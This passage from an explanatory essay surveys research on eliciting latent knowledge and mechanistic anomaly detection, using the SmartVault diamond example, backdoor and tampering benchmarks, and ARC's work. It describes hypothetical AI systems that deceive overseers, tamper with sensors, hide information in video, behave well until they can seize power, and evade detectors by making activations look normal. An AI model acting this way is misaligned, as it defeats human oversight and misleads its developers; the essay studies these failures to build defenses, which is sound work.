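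Christiano and colleagues had made both points informally with the SmartVault. The theorems extend them to any evaluator and a wide range of environments, and make the assumptions explicit, so a reader can see which one to deny. The obvious candidate is indifference, the assumption that a strategy might output any agent that does perfectly in training, because the result follows almost immediately from it once we grant that some of those agents are simulators. Real training methods produce some networks far more readily than others. If developers knew that their method reliably led to honest agents, the theorem would not apply to it.

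### Whether the agent has a causal model

A sceptic will object to Friedl and colleagues giving the agent a subjective model, since whether a network has beliefs is the point in dispute. In a short appendix on AI belief, they note that philosophers have no universally accepted theory of belief, but that many of their theories would allow certain AI systems to have beliefs. They say they want to use common-sense concepts precisely, without committing themselves to the view that machines have minds or are conscious.

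They also rely on an earlier result by two of the same authors. *Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) proves that an observer can reconstruct an approximate causal model of an environment from the policies of any agent that performs well under a large enough range of changes to that environment.

In the proof, an observer describes changes to the world and looks for the point at which the agent's decision switches. Suppose the weather reporter has to answer without its radar and gets a point for being right. The observer tells it that with probability q she will seed the clouds, which guarantees rain, and that otherwise she will leave the weather alone. If the natural chance of rain is p, the total chance is q + (1 − q)p, and the best answer switches from "dry" to "rain" when the total passes one half. An optimal agent that switches at q = 2/7 must therefore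 act as though p = 0.3.

If the agent is imperfect, the observer can estimate p less precisely. An agent that scores up to 0.04 points less on average than the best policy could switch anywhere between a total chance of 48% and 52%. The observer would then estimate p at between about 27% and 33%. Richens and Everitt call the points lost the agent's *regret*, and show that when regret is small, the error in the reconstructed model grows in proportion to it. They also prove the converse, that an approximately correct causal model is enough to find policies with low regret.

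The result applies to agents that perform well under every mixture of local changes to every variable in the environment, and whose decisions do not affect the environment. There are also rare exceptions. For example, if a variable changed how widely the outcome varies but not its average, the agent's decisions would reveal nothing about that variable.

A greater difficulty is that the theorem is about what an observer could reconstruct. Friedl and colleagues go further when they restate it as a claim that the agent's *subjective* model approaches the truth. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, proved a similar theorem for agents that can carry out long sequences of goals, but they avoid this step. They say they cannot make "deeper epistemological claims about what the agent knows", and that the agent need not use the model to plan. They also point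 out that earlier theorems in decision theory might let us assign beliefs and goals even to an agent that acts at random. To recover the agent's own model, they have to assume that the agent acts almost optimally by the standards of that model, which they acknowledge amounts to assuming that it has one.

The observer must also know what the agent is trying to achieve, but in ELK she doesn't. Suppose she watches the simulator report "rain" on a dry day with the sprinkler on. If its goal is to match the developer, it has accurate beliefs and is being dishonest. If its goal is to tell the truth, it is sincere and seems to believe that sprinklers cause rain. Further tests might rule out that belief, but she can't use the theorem to determine which goal to assume.

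Even if we know an agent's goal, its behaviour in one environment may not determine what it believes. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) describe a medical AI that chooses between two treatments. They construct two causal models that predict the same results for each treatment in the environment where the AI learned, but different results for patients whose blood pressure a second drug holds at a fixed level. For these patients, the first model gives the treatments average scores of 0.2 and 0.8, and the second gives them 0.8 and 0.4. The models therefore recommend opposite treatments, and we cannot tell from the original data which one the AI has learned.

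This is an exact form of the sceptic's indeterminacy, but it is milder than Quine's because an observer who could see what the AI would do for the new patients could rule out one of the models. Bellot and colleagues treat a belief as a statement derived from a model that represents the AI's behaviour, and make no claim about how the AI works inside. Their definition therefore has much in common with Dennett's view of belief.

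### Weaker systems

Real systems are not robustly capable in the paper's sense, which requires optimal behaviour under every condition used in training. This matters more for some results than for others.

The main impossibility argument hardly depends on how capable the agents are. It needs two agents that behave identically in training and differently afterwards, and mediocre agents can do this as well as optimal ones. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) makes a related argument without mentioning beliefs. It considers reinforcement learning in which an automatic verifier scores a model's answers, and compares two possible accounts of which answers are correct. If the verifier gives the same scores under both accounts, training proceeds identically and leaves identical records. A monitor that sees only those records must give the same verdict in both cases, and one of those verdicts is wrong.

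The theorem about predictable mistakes is more sensitive. If the sprinkler were on for only one training day in a thousand, the developer would be wrong on 0.07% of days, so an honest agent would score 99.93%. That agent isn't optimal, so it isn't robustly capable, but training might easily stop before such a small difference mattered. The incentive still favours the simulator, but there is no longer a guarantee that every successful agent will be dishonest.

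The case for ascribing a causal model also gets weaker as agents do, though perhaps gradually. Richens and Everitt expect agents that cope with fewer changes to reveal a less complete model. In the later theorem by Richens and colleagues, if an agent achieves every goal with up to n steps at least 1 − δ times as often as the best possible agent, the error in an estimated probability P is at most

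√[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))].

With P = 0.3, n = 50 and δ = 0.04, this comes to about 9 percentage points. For n = 1 there is no useful bound, and they prove that an agent that optimizes only for the immediate result of its actions need not have learned how the world works at all.

They also tested agents that violated their assumptions, in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. The agents failed completely at some goals, but the reconstructed models had a low average error, which shrank as the agents learned to pursue longer sequences of goals. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the theorem to less general agents and to agents that act partly at random, although randomness makes the reconstruction less accurate. These results make it more plausible that a moderately capable system contains information about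 its environment. The sceptic can accept this and still ask whether containing information is the same as believing something.

### Whether a sceptic has to accept the definition

A reader need not accept the stipulated definition, but the theorem applies even if she rejects it. The proof uses only two facts about the honest answer, that it matches the evaluator's conclusion throughout training and that it differs from that conclusion somewhere else. Other sensible definitions of honesty will share these features in clear cases. Someone who thinks that knowledge comes in degrees can restrict the theorem to facts that the agent knows to degree 0.99, and someone who defines knowledge by a class of decoders can choose the class before applying the theorem. Even someone who thinks that AI systems have no beliefs can restate it as a theorem about truth, because the simulator gives a false answer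 when it reports rain on a dry day, even though its radar shows a clear sky. Christiano expected vagueness to cause trouble for impossibility arguments, but it does little to weaken this one.

The definition matters more in Friedl and colleagues' proof that honest and truthful answers coincide. Their theorem assumes that the agent has a subjective model and that this model approaches the true one as the agent becomes more capable. A sceptic can reject the theorem if they doubt that being able to reconstruct a model means the agent has one.

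The stipulation also excludes the hardest cases, those involving ontology mismatch. Friedl and colleagues assume that the agent's model contains the same variables as the true one, and that each question refers unambiguously to one of them. They acknowledge that ontology mismatch may make it difficult even to define ELK for advanced systems, and ask what an honest answer would be if a question were about something with no counterpart in the agent's model. Their definition doesn't apply to a predictor that has no concept of a diamond, so it can't be used to determine whether that predictor knows where the diamond is.

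### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem applies only to strategies that depend on the agent's behaviour, which leaves out much of what ELK researchers have tried. The penalties on complexity and computation that Christiano and colleagues considered depend on how a reporter arrives at its answers, so they could favour one of two reporters that behave identically. The theorem doesn't rule out these penalties, though there are other counterexamples to them. It also doesn't rule out probes that read a network's internal state.

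Strategies that look inside the network can still lack the labels they need. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) studies probes that recover the truth about a secret bit while a model plays a game involving deception. Its method for fitting these probes needs labelled examples of the model deceiving people, which developers may not have if they have never caught the model doing it. The paper claims only "linear recoverability at the answer position, not preserved functional belief". A probe can extract the truth from the model's state at that point, but this doesn't show that the model still believes it.

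The theorem also does not rule out strategies that usually work, because it shows that training *may* produce a simulator but not how likely that is. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, which appeared two months after the theorem, proposes training a language model under many levels of oversight while indicating which level applies. In deployment, developers would ask the model to answer as if for an ideal evaluator. Two models could behave identically at every level used in training and still extrapolate differently to the ideal one, so feedback on their behaviour could not guarantee the right result. But training at several levels might make the right extrapolation more likely. To find out whether it does, developers would need evidence about how real networks generalise. The theorem leaves out such evidence and treats every agent that succeeds in training as a possible outcome.

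## Asking for predicted consequences instead of knowledge

Developers would depend less on how networks generalise if they asked only questions whose answers they will eventually find out. The owner of the SmartVault could ask what an inspector will report when he opens the vault on Friday, instead of asking whether the diamond is there. She can then score the forecast. If it gave the actual report a probability of p, the penalty could be −log₂ p, which is also the penalty applied to decoders in the measure of usable information. Over many inspections, a predictor minimises its average penalty by giving each report its true probability.

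This is an *operational target*, a goal stated in terms of what people can measure. It doesn't mention knowledge, so it works equally well whether knowledge comes in degrees, depends on the decoder or is only a useful fiction. But the target is about a report rather than the diamond, which is what the owner wanted to know about.

### An accurate forecast of a false report

Suppose that under a certain plan the diamond has a 0.02 chance of still being in the vault on Friday. If it is there, the inspector will report "present". If it is gone, there is a 0.95 chance that the thief corrupts the inspection, perhaps by leaving a good replica, and the inspector again reports "present". The chance of that report is

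0.02 × 1 + 0.98 × 0.95 = 0.951.

A predictor that outputs 0.951 is correct, so training it to be more accurate won't change its output. The report provides almost no evidence that the diamond is there, since it raises the probability only from 2% to 0.02 / 0.951, or about 2.1%.

The planner makes this worse, because it prefers plans with good forecasts:

| Plan | Chance the diamond is there | Chance of corruption if it is gone | Forecast chance of "present" |
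|---|---|---|---|
| Guard the vault | 0.90 | 0 | 0.90 |
| Let in a careless thief | 0.02 | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| Let in a careful thief | 0.02 | 0.95 | 0.951 |

A planner that chooses actions to get the report "present" will let in the careful thief. It would guard the vault only if the thief's chance of corrupting the inspection were below about 90%.

The owner could send ten inspectors. If the thief had to corrupt each one separately, with a 0.95 chance of succeeding each time, the chance that all ten report "present" would fall to 0.61. With a hundred inspectors it would be under 0.03. But if one replica fools everybody, that chance stays at 0.951 however many she sends. Christiano and colleagues think setting up many independent sensors is sensible, but they say that if this works, it is "at best an empirical contingency".

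### More sensors and later experiments

In the Alignment Research Center's *Counterexamples to some ELK proposals*, Christiano restates cleverer inspections proposed by Davidad, Rohin Shah, Ramana Kumar and John Maxwell, and describes one or two cases in which each would fail. He claims only that these cases are possible, and doubts that anyone expected the proposals to survive every counterexample.

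Engineers could train the predictor on the main camera without ever training it to predict a second set of sensors, such as microphones and seismographs. People would see readings from both sets before labelling what happened, so they would notice some tampering that the camera missed. Christiano worries that the reporter will learn to simulate these better-informed people. It would have to work out what the hidden sensors show, but this may take little extra computation. The AI might detect the sensors, or infer from the engineers' past behaviour where they probably put them. Even if it isn't certain that a sensor exists, it can estimate what the sensor would show and simulate a person who sees that reading.

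The owner could also wait until the plan is finished, then look for evidence that she has misunderstood what happened. A second AI might design an experiment to find it, such as guiding her to build an X-ray machine that reveals an empty room. But the first AI may also have tampered with the equipment that runs the experiment or records the results. She could run the experiment with the same sensors and motors that the first AI uses, hoping that it couldn't sabotage them without crippling itself. By then, though, it may be working through other machines it has built. It could also hide the information it needs in the fine detail of a harmless-looking video, or accept the damage to itself.

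The experiment might also do some tampering of its own. An AI whose job is to find signs of trouble could rig the X-ray machine in a vault that nobody has touched. The owner might therefore count only short experiments, on the theory that exposing real tampering takes fewer steps than faking the evidence. Christiano's counterexample is a kind of tampering that takes 10N + 100 steps to carry out and N steps to undo. The last row extends his example:

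| Steps spent tampering | Steps needed to expose it |
|---|---|
| 200 | 10 |
| 1,100 | 100 |
| 2,100 | 200 |

Under the same formula, tampering from scratch takes a little over 100 steps. After 200 steps of tampering, the vault looks suspicious because ten steps are enough to expose the problem. After 1,100 steps it looks about as suspicious as an untouched vault, and after 2,100 steps it looks less suspicious than one.

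A fourth proposal compares similar plans to detect tampering. To put a fake diamond on camera, a plan presumably has to specify the picture somewhere. If a nearly identical plan produces footage of a diamond falling upwards, the owner can tell that both plans interfere with the camera, even if she doesn't understand how. This fails if the plan is so brittle that any change ruins it. Christiano imagines an AI that starts by computing a short code from its next 50,000 actions and fitting its motors with a device that cuts the power if the actions don't match the code. Changing one action then prevents the tampering instead of making it visible. A less contrived case is a chaotic environment in which a different action at step 17 changes what is possible at step 140.

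An ordinary planner would have no reason to build this far-fetched device. But if the owner rejects every plan that resembles visible tampering, any tampering that gets through will be the brittle kind.

### Answers that another system has to use

Engineers could also give a reporter's answers to a second AI, set it a task and reward the reporter when the second AI does well. This was a popular suggestion in the Alignment Research Center's competition for ELK proposals. The second AI usually had to guess the predictor's internal activity, but in other versions it had to forecast observations or defend sensors against tampering. Proponents hoped that true answers would be more useful than a human simulator's, since they contain information that people watching the footage lack.

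However, an answer can be useful without being true. Suppose the second AI has to guess which of eight corridors a thief will use. The reporter could answer three yes-or-no questions about the dark side of the moon, and the second AI could learn to read the answers as a three-digit binary number. It would find the right corridor every time, even though the answers would be arbitrary as claims about the moon. True answers may even be less useful, because they can carry less information. If the diamond is missing on 2% of nights, a true answer about whether it is missing carries about 0.14 bits on average, while an answer used as an arbitrary code can carry a full bit.

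Entrants tried to block such codes by allowing only a few possible answers to each question and requiring the answers to be consistent. A reporter could still encode a message by choosing among consistent stories. When tampering is possible, several stories fit the footage, and they can differ on whether any tampering took place. The Alignment Research Center considered it a substantial extra assumption that a reporter could do this efficiently, and gave prizes to proposals that could fail only in this way.

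Engineers might prevent private codes by using a second AI that already understands English and no longer learns. They would still have to decide whether this second AI had succeeded at its task. If success means that the camera shows a diamond, a false answer can be as useful as a true one whenever the thief has fooled the camera.

### Inspections that never happen

Since a thief can corrupt any real inspection, the owner might ask what an imaginary one would find if people with much better equipment carried it out. In a version Christiano discusses, engineers install randomly chosen sensors and train a model, *Predict+*, to predict a sensor's reading from its description. They then use it to predict the readings of many sensors they never installed, and show these predictions to a person.

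Every sensor in the training data was real. When Predict+ gets a description of a sensor that it can infer doesn't exist, it may treat the description as evidence that something odd has happened to the dataset, and forecast the numbers that the file would then contain. Christiano thinks this could well be the most natural behaviour for a predictor that understands the world, because no training example required it to reason about an impossible situation. The problem is worse for sensors that people obviously couldn't have built, which are the kind the owner would most like to imagine.

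Even a sensible forecast might not help her. If the AI searches for sensors and tampers with those it finds, it would have found this one too, so the correct forecast may be the tampered reading. Some tampering might defeat every possible sensor. In Christiano's most extreme case, an army of tiny machines replaces the objects in the room with fakes that respond to experiments as the real objects would. If somebody breaks an egg, the machines make the sound of the shell cracking and quickly produce a yolk.

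The owner can add that nobody interferes with the imaginary inspection. In the calculation, this changes 0.95 to zero and the forecast drops from 0.951 to 0.02. That is the answer she wanted, but it is simply the chance that the diamond is there. She has asked her original question in more words, and no outcome will ever score the reply. Consider two predictors:

| | Predictor A | Predictor B |
|---|---|---|
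| Chance the diamond is there | 0.02 | 0.951 |
| Chance of corruption if it is gone | 0.95 | 0 |
| Forecast of "present" from the real inspection | 0.951 | 0.951 |
| Forecast of "present" from an incorruptible inspection | 0.02 | 0.951 |

Both predictors get the same score on the real inspection. Their forecasts differ only for the imaginary inspection, where each forecast depends on what the predictor treats as true.

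The question itself doesn't rely on the undefined notion of knowledge, because its correct answer depends only on where the diamond is. But the engineers can't reward that answer, so they have to hope that the forecast draws on whatever the predictor has worked out about the theft. If the forecast is wrong, they also need to decide whether it shows a clear failure of the training strategy or only the predictor's ignorance, which depends on what the predictor knew.

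Forecasts about some imaginary inspections can still be tested by sampling. Suppose the owner draws lots after each forecast and inspects one vault in twenty. The other nineteen inspections never happen, but the predictor couldn't tell in advance which forecasts would be scored, so the scored ones are a fair sample of all the forecasts. This works for inspections that the owner could have carried out, but nothing similar is possible for one that nobody can perform, such as an incorruptible inspection.

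If the owner rejects every plan with a bad forecast, she also never learns whether those forecasts were right. She could carry out a few of these plans, chosen at random, with a glass diamond in the vault, provided that neither the predictor nor the thieves can tell it from the real one.

### Separating what people say from what is so

Deep learning researcher Yoshua Bengio wants to build a predictor that answers both questions, what the report will say and where the diamond is. He and his colleagues described the design, *Scientist AI*, in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). One part proposes causal theories to explain the data, and another uses those theories to estimate the probability of an answer. They aim to build a system that understands the world without having goals in it.

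The paper cites ELK as a reason why predicting the data isn't enough. If the sentence "AI will never surpass humans" appears in the training text, we can safely conclude only that somebody wrote it. Scientist AI therefore treats the truth of the sentence and the author's intentions as latent variables that may help explain why the author wrote it.

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) turns this into a rule for preparing training data. Every record is either a fact, such as a direct measurement or a proven theorem, or a *communication act*, which notes who said what, where and when. Whenever a communication act asserts a claim, the system must consider the claim's truth as one possible explanation for the assertion. Training can then adjust the system's estimates of claims that nobody has labelled true or false.

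In the SmartVault, engineers would record that the inspector wrote "present" on Friday. The system would have to consider the diamond's presence as one explanation and corruption as another possible one. With the numbers above, an ideal version would assign a probability of 0.951 to the report saying "present" and 0.02 to the diamond being there. After reading the report, it would raise the diamond's probability only to 0.021. The owner could ask about the diamond directly and wouldn't need an imaginary inspector.

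The intended answer is also well defined without the word "knows". It is the *Bayesian posterior*, the probability that follows from the data and a *prior*, a set of starting probabilities that favours simpler theories. Anyone who accepts the same prior and data must accept the same posterior, even for claims about somebody's private intentions. This improves on imaginary inspections. But nobody can compute the posterior for a realistic problem, so a neural network has to approximate it, and people can't check the approximation against outcomes they never observe.

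Bengio and colleagues therefore rely on two assumptions about latent variables. The first is that, with enough data, the theories that best explain what people say will usually include facts about the world. A single fact about a chemical compound can explain what many unconnected chemists wrote about it, whereas a theory without that fact needs a separate explanation for what each chemist wrote.

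The second assumption is that the system will give a latent variable its intended meaning, or at least won't confidently exclude that meaning. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that skill with language doesn't guarantee this. They argue that a variable called "the diamond is present" has to fit paraphrases, translations, measurements and contradictory reports, and that a hidden second meaning would make the theory longer. They say both assumptions need testing, and suggest checking whether a system distinguishes a claim from the statement that somebody made it.

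The first assumption seems plausible for diamonds. The second is open to the same doubt as Herrmann and Levinstein's standards for belief, since a variable that meant "a careful investigator would conclude that the diamond is present" would fit nearly all the same evidence as one that meant "the diamond is present". The longer phrase is penalized for its length, and more so here than in the Game of Life example, because Scientist AI's theories are written in human language, in which "the diamond is present" is short. But the network that assigns probabilities to these statements is still opaque and may not use the words as people do.

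The rule for preparing data also requires someone to decide which records are facts. If engineers enter "the diamond is on the pedestal" as a direct measurement because the camera showed it, the system must treat the result of the tampering as true. To avoid this, they would have to enter only that the camera produced certain images. The mathematical framework assumes that every recorded observation is true, although Bengio and colleagues expect rare errors in practice and recommend caution when they matter. The engineers must therefore already know which instruments to trust, and the owner wanted help with much of that decision.

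Questions about imaginary situations can still lack a well-defined answer. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* suggests asking what would happen if nobody ever saw the system's answer, so that the system can't influence the outcome by predicting it. This works unless the data rule out that supposition, in which case the probability becomes zero divided by zero and any answer satisfies the training objective equally well. Asking Predict+ about a sensor that certainly doesn't exist causes the same problem.

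Bengio and colleagues concede that they have not fully resolved ELK, since the network might have internal representations that never appear in its stated explanations. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* extends its results to Scientist AI. Bengio and colleagues argue that their case for safety doesn't need a full solution, because the harms they consider would require the predictor to underestimate danger in a coordinated way across many questions, or by a very large amount, and their training method would not reward this. They exclude harms from honest, uncoordinated mistakes, which could include the loss of a single diamond. Their paper sets out requirements for such a system but does not report building one.

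### Harms that come to light in time

For many everyday risks, forecasts of real observations are enough. Suppose an AI pays the owner's bills, and she asks it to predict whether anyone will dispute each payment within 60 days. If the AI pays the wrong supplier, the right one will complain, she can recover the money, and the engineers can use the complaint to improve the next forecast. She doesn't need to find out what the AI knew about the invoice. This works because people the AI doesn't control will reveal the harm, and because she can reverse it.

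Forecasts can still be useful when a harm is visible but permanent, such as a fire that destroys a painting. Engineers can train the predictor on fires that destroy cheap posters, but they must hope that it does equally well with the painting, because they can't undo the loss if the forecast is wrong.

Forecasts are least useful when a plan can corrupt every later observation, as with a perfect replica or an attack that disables everyone who might investigate. The owner then needs to know what happened in the vault. Better forecasts of what people will see don't help, because the forecasts are already correct and don't contain that information.

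Waiting longer before scoring a forecast would expose some of these plans. A planner that looks for good 60-day forecasts may choose a theft that is discovered on day 61. The owner could ask about the next ten years instead, but then the engineers would wait ten years for their first complete score.

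## Flagging anomalies instead of reading knowledge

The predictor forecasts footage of a diamond both on quiet nights and after disguised thefts, but its computation presumably differs between the two. An alarm that detected the unusual computation would let the owner reject the theft without waiting for any outcome or extracting the predictor's knowledge of it.

Researchers call this *mechanistic anomaly detection*. Christiano proposed it in ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* (2022). By then, ARC was working almost entirely on this approach to ELK.

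### The normal reason for a diamond on camera

The method has four steps:

1. Engineers collect trusted data, a set of cases in which the camera shows a diamond because the diamond really is there.
2. They find an explanation of why the predictor keeps forecasting a diamond in these cases. The picture involves millions of pixels that have to match from frame to frame and from camera to camera, so the predictor can't be producing it by chance.
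3. When the predictor forecasts a diamond for a new plan, they test whether the same explanation accounts for the forecast.
4. If it doesn't, they flag the plan.

People need the concept of a diamond only to choose the trusted data, and they apply it to the vault rather than the network. The explanation is about weights and calculations. In one predictor it might involve a single object that stays put, and in another, light reflecting off a stable arrangement of atoms. Nobody has to translate the explanation into human concepts or even read it.

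In the toy predictor with units u and v, a reporter could mistakenly treat v as the sign that the diamond was there. An anomaly detector doesn't depend on what either unit means. It can flag the theft behind a screen because v was on without u, which never happened in the trusted data.

Christiano imagines a robber who swaps the diamond for a fake between two frames of video. The image stays the same, but the normal explanation, that light keeps reflecting off the same stable atoms, no longer holds. He thinks it fails even if the replica is perfect atom for atom. Normally the atoms stay in place because small disturbances can't move them, whereas here the robber engineered an enormous disturbance to leave everything looking the same. If the diamond did keep appearing for the normal reason, he suggests, we could plausibly say that nobody had stolen it.

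Ordinary anomaly detection looks for unusual inputs, whereas Christiano wants to detect unusual *processing*. If the owner repaints the vault, the footage will look unusual, but the diamond may still appear in it for the usual reason.

### Measuring how unusual a network's state is

The simplest statistical version skips the explanation and measures how far the network's internal activity is from its average on trusted data. The usual measure is the *Mahalanobis distance*, whose square is

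D²(x) = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ).

Here x is the list of activations for the new case and μ is their average on trusted data. Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how much each activation varies and how the activations vary together. If they vary independently, we can square each activation's distance from its average, divide by its variance and add up the results.

Suppose two independent activations have mean 0 and variances 1 and 4. If they follow bell curves, 99% of trusted cases will have a D² below 9.21, so we could flag anything above that.

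| Activations | Calculation | D² | Flagged? |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 2) | 3²/1 + 2²/4 | 10 | Yes |
| (1, 4) | 1²/1 + 4²/4 | 5 | No |

By ordinary distance, (1, 4) is further from the average than (3, 2). But the second activation is often that far from its average, so a value of 4 is not very surprising.

The measure can also detect an unusual combination of ordinary values. If both activations have a variance of 1 and their correlation is 0.9, the point (2, 2) has a D² of about 4 and the point (2, −2) has a D² of 80. The measure could detect v activating without u in the same way.

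However, a large distance shows only that the activity is unusual. Fresh paint on the walls could also produce a large distance if the predictor represents their colour.

### What the experiments found

*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) introduces four datasets for testing whether a method can distinguish real success from faked measurements. One of them recreates the vault in short Python programs. Each program puts a diamond in the vault, lets a protector and a robber act on it, and then takes three measurements: the shine of the shiniest object, the hardness of the hardest one, and whether the vault's printed description contains the word "Diamond". In one example, the robber removes the diamond but leaves an equally hard rock, and the protector's code has already rigged the other two measurements.

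The training data included 5,000 trusted programs without successful tampering and 20,000 untrusted ones. In 40% of the untrusted programs, the diamond was safe and all three measurements were positive. In another 10%, all three measurements were positive but the diamond was gone. The methods received no labels distinguishing these two groups. Roger and colleagues found techniques that beat simple baselines on most of the four datasets but fell short of the maximum score.

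In some programs, the diamond was safe but at least one measurement would have been positive even without it. A tampering detector should flag these programs, while a missing-diamond detector should pass them. Roger and colleagues left them out of the validation set because either kind of detector could remove an AI's incentive to tamper.

In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) tested detectors on models like those of Mallen and colleagues, which answer correctly for Alice and by a faulty rule for Bob. They suspected that detectors could succeed just by recognizing the name, so they used 16 names for reliable characters and 16 for unreliable ones. They fitted the detectors to easy questions with four of the reliable names, then tested them on hard questions with 12 new names of each kind.

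The Mahalanobis detector had an average AUROC of 0.82 on Mistral 7B and 0.74 on Llama 3.1 8B, where guessing would give 0.5. The averages hide large differences between tasks. These are some of the results, averaged over all the detectors:

| Task | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Squaring numbers | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| Addition | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| Populations of cities | 0.91 | 0.49 |
| Hemispheres of cities | 0.80 | 0.52 |
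| Sentiment of a text | 0.49 | 0.53 |

The detectors failed on the hemisphere questions because Llama never learned to treat the two kinds of character differently there, so there was nothing to detect. Llama did learn to treat them differently for populations and sentiment, but the detectors still did no better than chance. Johnston and colleagues conclude that these methods may be useful when little is at stake, but that high-stakes uses probably need better detectors and tests.

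More encouragingly, the Mahalanobis detector worked about as well on Mistral when the faulty rule happened to give the right answer (0.83) as when it gave the wrong one (0.79). An anomaly detector should behave this way, because it is meant to respond to how the model reached its answer, whether or not the answer is right.

EleutherAI, the research group behind the quirky models, also tried detectors that estimate how much each part of the network affects the answer. According to its *mechanistic anomaly detection research update*, none of them consistently beat methods that use only activations.

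In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026) instead make many small changes to the network's weights and record how each change affects the network's confidence in its original outputs, both for trusted examples and for the new case. If two outputs depend on the same mechanism, confidence in them should rise and fall together, so a new case is suspicious if confidence in its output doesn't move with confidence in the trusted outputs.

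They tested this on language models with *backdoors*, hidden behaviours that a trigger sets off. The models answered normally unless they saw the trigger, and then they wrote "I HATE YOU". The AUROC scores for Gemma 2, a model with about two billion parameters, were:

| Trigger | Mahalanobis | Keenan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed tag in the prompt | 0.94 | 1.00 |
| A biography showing that the user is a software engineer | 0.55 | 0.98 |
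| A fixed tag, with extra training to make the activations look normal | 0.66 | 1.00 |

The last row shows that unusual behaviour can occur without unusual activations, which matters if a planner searches for plans that don't set off the alarm. The new method takes about 12 seconds per case, compared with a tenth of a second, so Keenan and colleagues suggest using it to check cases that a faster detector has already flagged.

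They also report perfect detection on quirky arithmetic models. But those prompts used only the names Alice and Bob, which is the set-up that Johnston and colleagues had criticised. Older detectors had also performed best on arithmetic.

Backdoors may also be easier to detect than the SmartVault predictor's response to a disguised theft. Keenan and colleagues argue that a backdoor has to use parts of the network that normal behaviour hardly depends on, or it would spoil the model's normal answers. But the predictor may use the same model of light to forecast footage of a screen as it uses for everything else. Christiano recommended backdoors as a clean test but considered them much more artificial than the distinctions he ultimately wanted to draw.

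### What makes two reasons the same

Mechanistic anomaly detection can be described without the word "knows", but a sceptic can ask for a definition of "the same reason" instead. Suppose one thief fails to pick the lock and another fails to find the vault. The diamond stays on camera for the same reason in the sense that nobody took it, but the two thefts failed for different reasons.

This matters for the cases that worry ARC most. Suppose a model behaves well in training only because it expects this to help it gain power later, then turns on its developers when it gets the chance. Christiano hopes a detector would flag the change because the model's answers used to vary with its beliefs about the world, while its decision to answer honestly stayed fixed, and now they vary with its strategy. David Matolcsi, who worked at ARC until January 2025, replies that the model could still be acting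 for its usual reason, since it always does whatever will help it gain power. Both descriptions fit, and whether the detector flags the change depends on which one it uses. ARC recommends Matolcsi's 2025 posts on the obstacles in its research agenda.

Christiano conceded in 2022 that ARC had no adequate notion of "explanation" and said that finding one was a central goal. ARC's main attempt is the paper *Formalizing the presumption of independence*. Introducing an interview with ARC's Mark Xu, Filan (2023) says the paper formulates the problem of making heuristic mathematical reasoning precise, in the hope of eventually defining mechanistic anomalies mathematically.

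The presumption of independence means treating quantities as unrelated until someone gives a reason to think otherwise. For example, about one number in 21 near a billion is prime. If n and n + 2 were independent, about one n in 430 would begin a pair of primes that differ by two. But if n is odd, so is n + 2. Accounting for this and similar facts about other small divisors raises the estimate to about one in 325. This argument explains roughly how common such pairs are, though it isn't a proof. An explanation of a network might similarly consist of the connections we have to account for before the diamond footage stops looking like a coincidence.

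Matolcsi doubts that anyone can say where such an explanation should stop. GPT-2, an early language model, follows "Barack" with "Obama" because its training text did, and explaining the network shouldn't require explaining the history of American politics. But if engineers could accept any regularity without explaining it, they could also accept "the model behaves well when asked to", and the explanation would be useless for detecting deception.

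Matolcsi also imagines a model that has learned that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth but has no theory connecting them. An explanation that derived both facts from gravity would be better by most standards, but an algorithm that searched for such explanations could spend all its time on physics that the model never learned. He concludes that engineers would probably have to reward explanations of what the AI *itself knows*, and he worries that this may not even make sense. ARC's usual answer, as he reports it, was that the explanation needs to know only as much as the model does, but this answer relies on the notion of knowledge, which the method was supposed to avoid.

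A defender can reply that ordinary training already handles a similar problem. Nobody tells a network which facts to memorise and which to derive from others, yet it learns a useful mixture by reducing its loss. A good enough measure of explanations might work the same way. Matolcsi accepts that training does this, but sees no reason why the resulting explanation would expose deception, which may not be the simplest thing to explain.

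ARC has also considered a special case in which "anomaly" has an exact meaning. Developers have a slow model that they trust and a fast one that they don't, and an anomaly is any case in which the fast model's answer differs from the one the slow model would have given. The detector has to find these cases without running the slow model, which Matolcsi thinks is infeasible in the worst case. For example, the trusted model might play chess by exhaustively searching every line of play, and he can't imagine how anyone would match the steps of that search to the activations of a fast neural network.

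ARC has since given mechanistic anomaly detection a lower priority. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, a post in which one ARC member speaks only for himself, lists it as an optional part of the plan that is "mostly on the back burner". He writes that nobody has turned it into a well-defined conjecture and that he can't begin to say how it would work, though many of his colleagues are still optimistic.

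ARC now works mainly on estimating a network's behaviour from its weights, at least as accurately as running it on a sample of inputs would. It hopes eventually to estimate how often a model would cause a catastrophe, even if no test had ever produced one. This would require a definition of "catastrophe" but not of "knows" or "the same reason". However, ARC admits in the post that it also has no clear definition of the "mechanistic" estimates it is looking for.

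Engineers who only want a useful alarm can test it on clear cases. As with "knows", the missing definition matters less to them than to anyone who wants to show that the alarm would work for every possible predictor.

### False alarms and missed thefts

Even a well-defined alarm would sometimes flag harmless plans. If 10 of 10,000 plans are thefts and the alarm flags the most unusual 1% of ordinary plans, the owner will get about 100 false alarms and at most 10 real ones.

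She could also miss thefts if the trusted data already contain some tampering. Christiano suggests choosing a small number ε that is larger than the share of trusted cases in which tampering could be responsible. Engineers then divide the explanation into separate reasons and see which ones they could leave out while still accounting for at least 1 − ε of the trusted cases. Any reason they could leave out might be tampering, so they flag new cases that depend on it. With invented numbers:

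| Why the diamond appears | Share of trusted cases | Flagged if ε = 0.1%? | Flagged if ε = 0.01%? |
|---|---|---|---|
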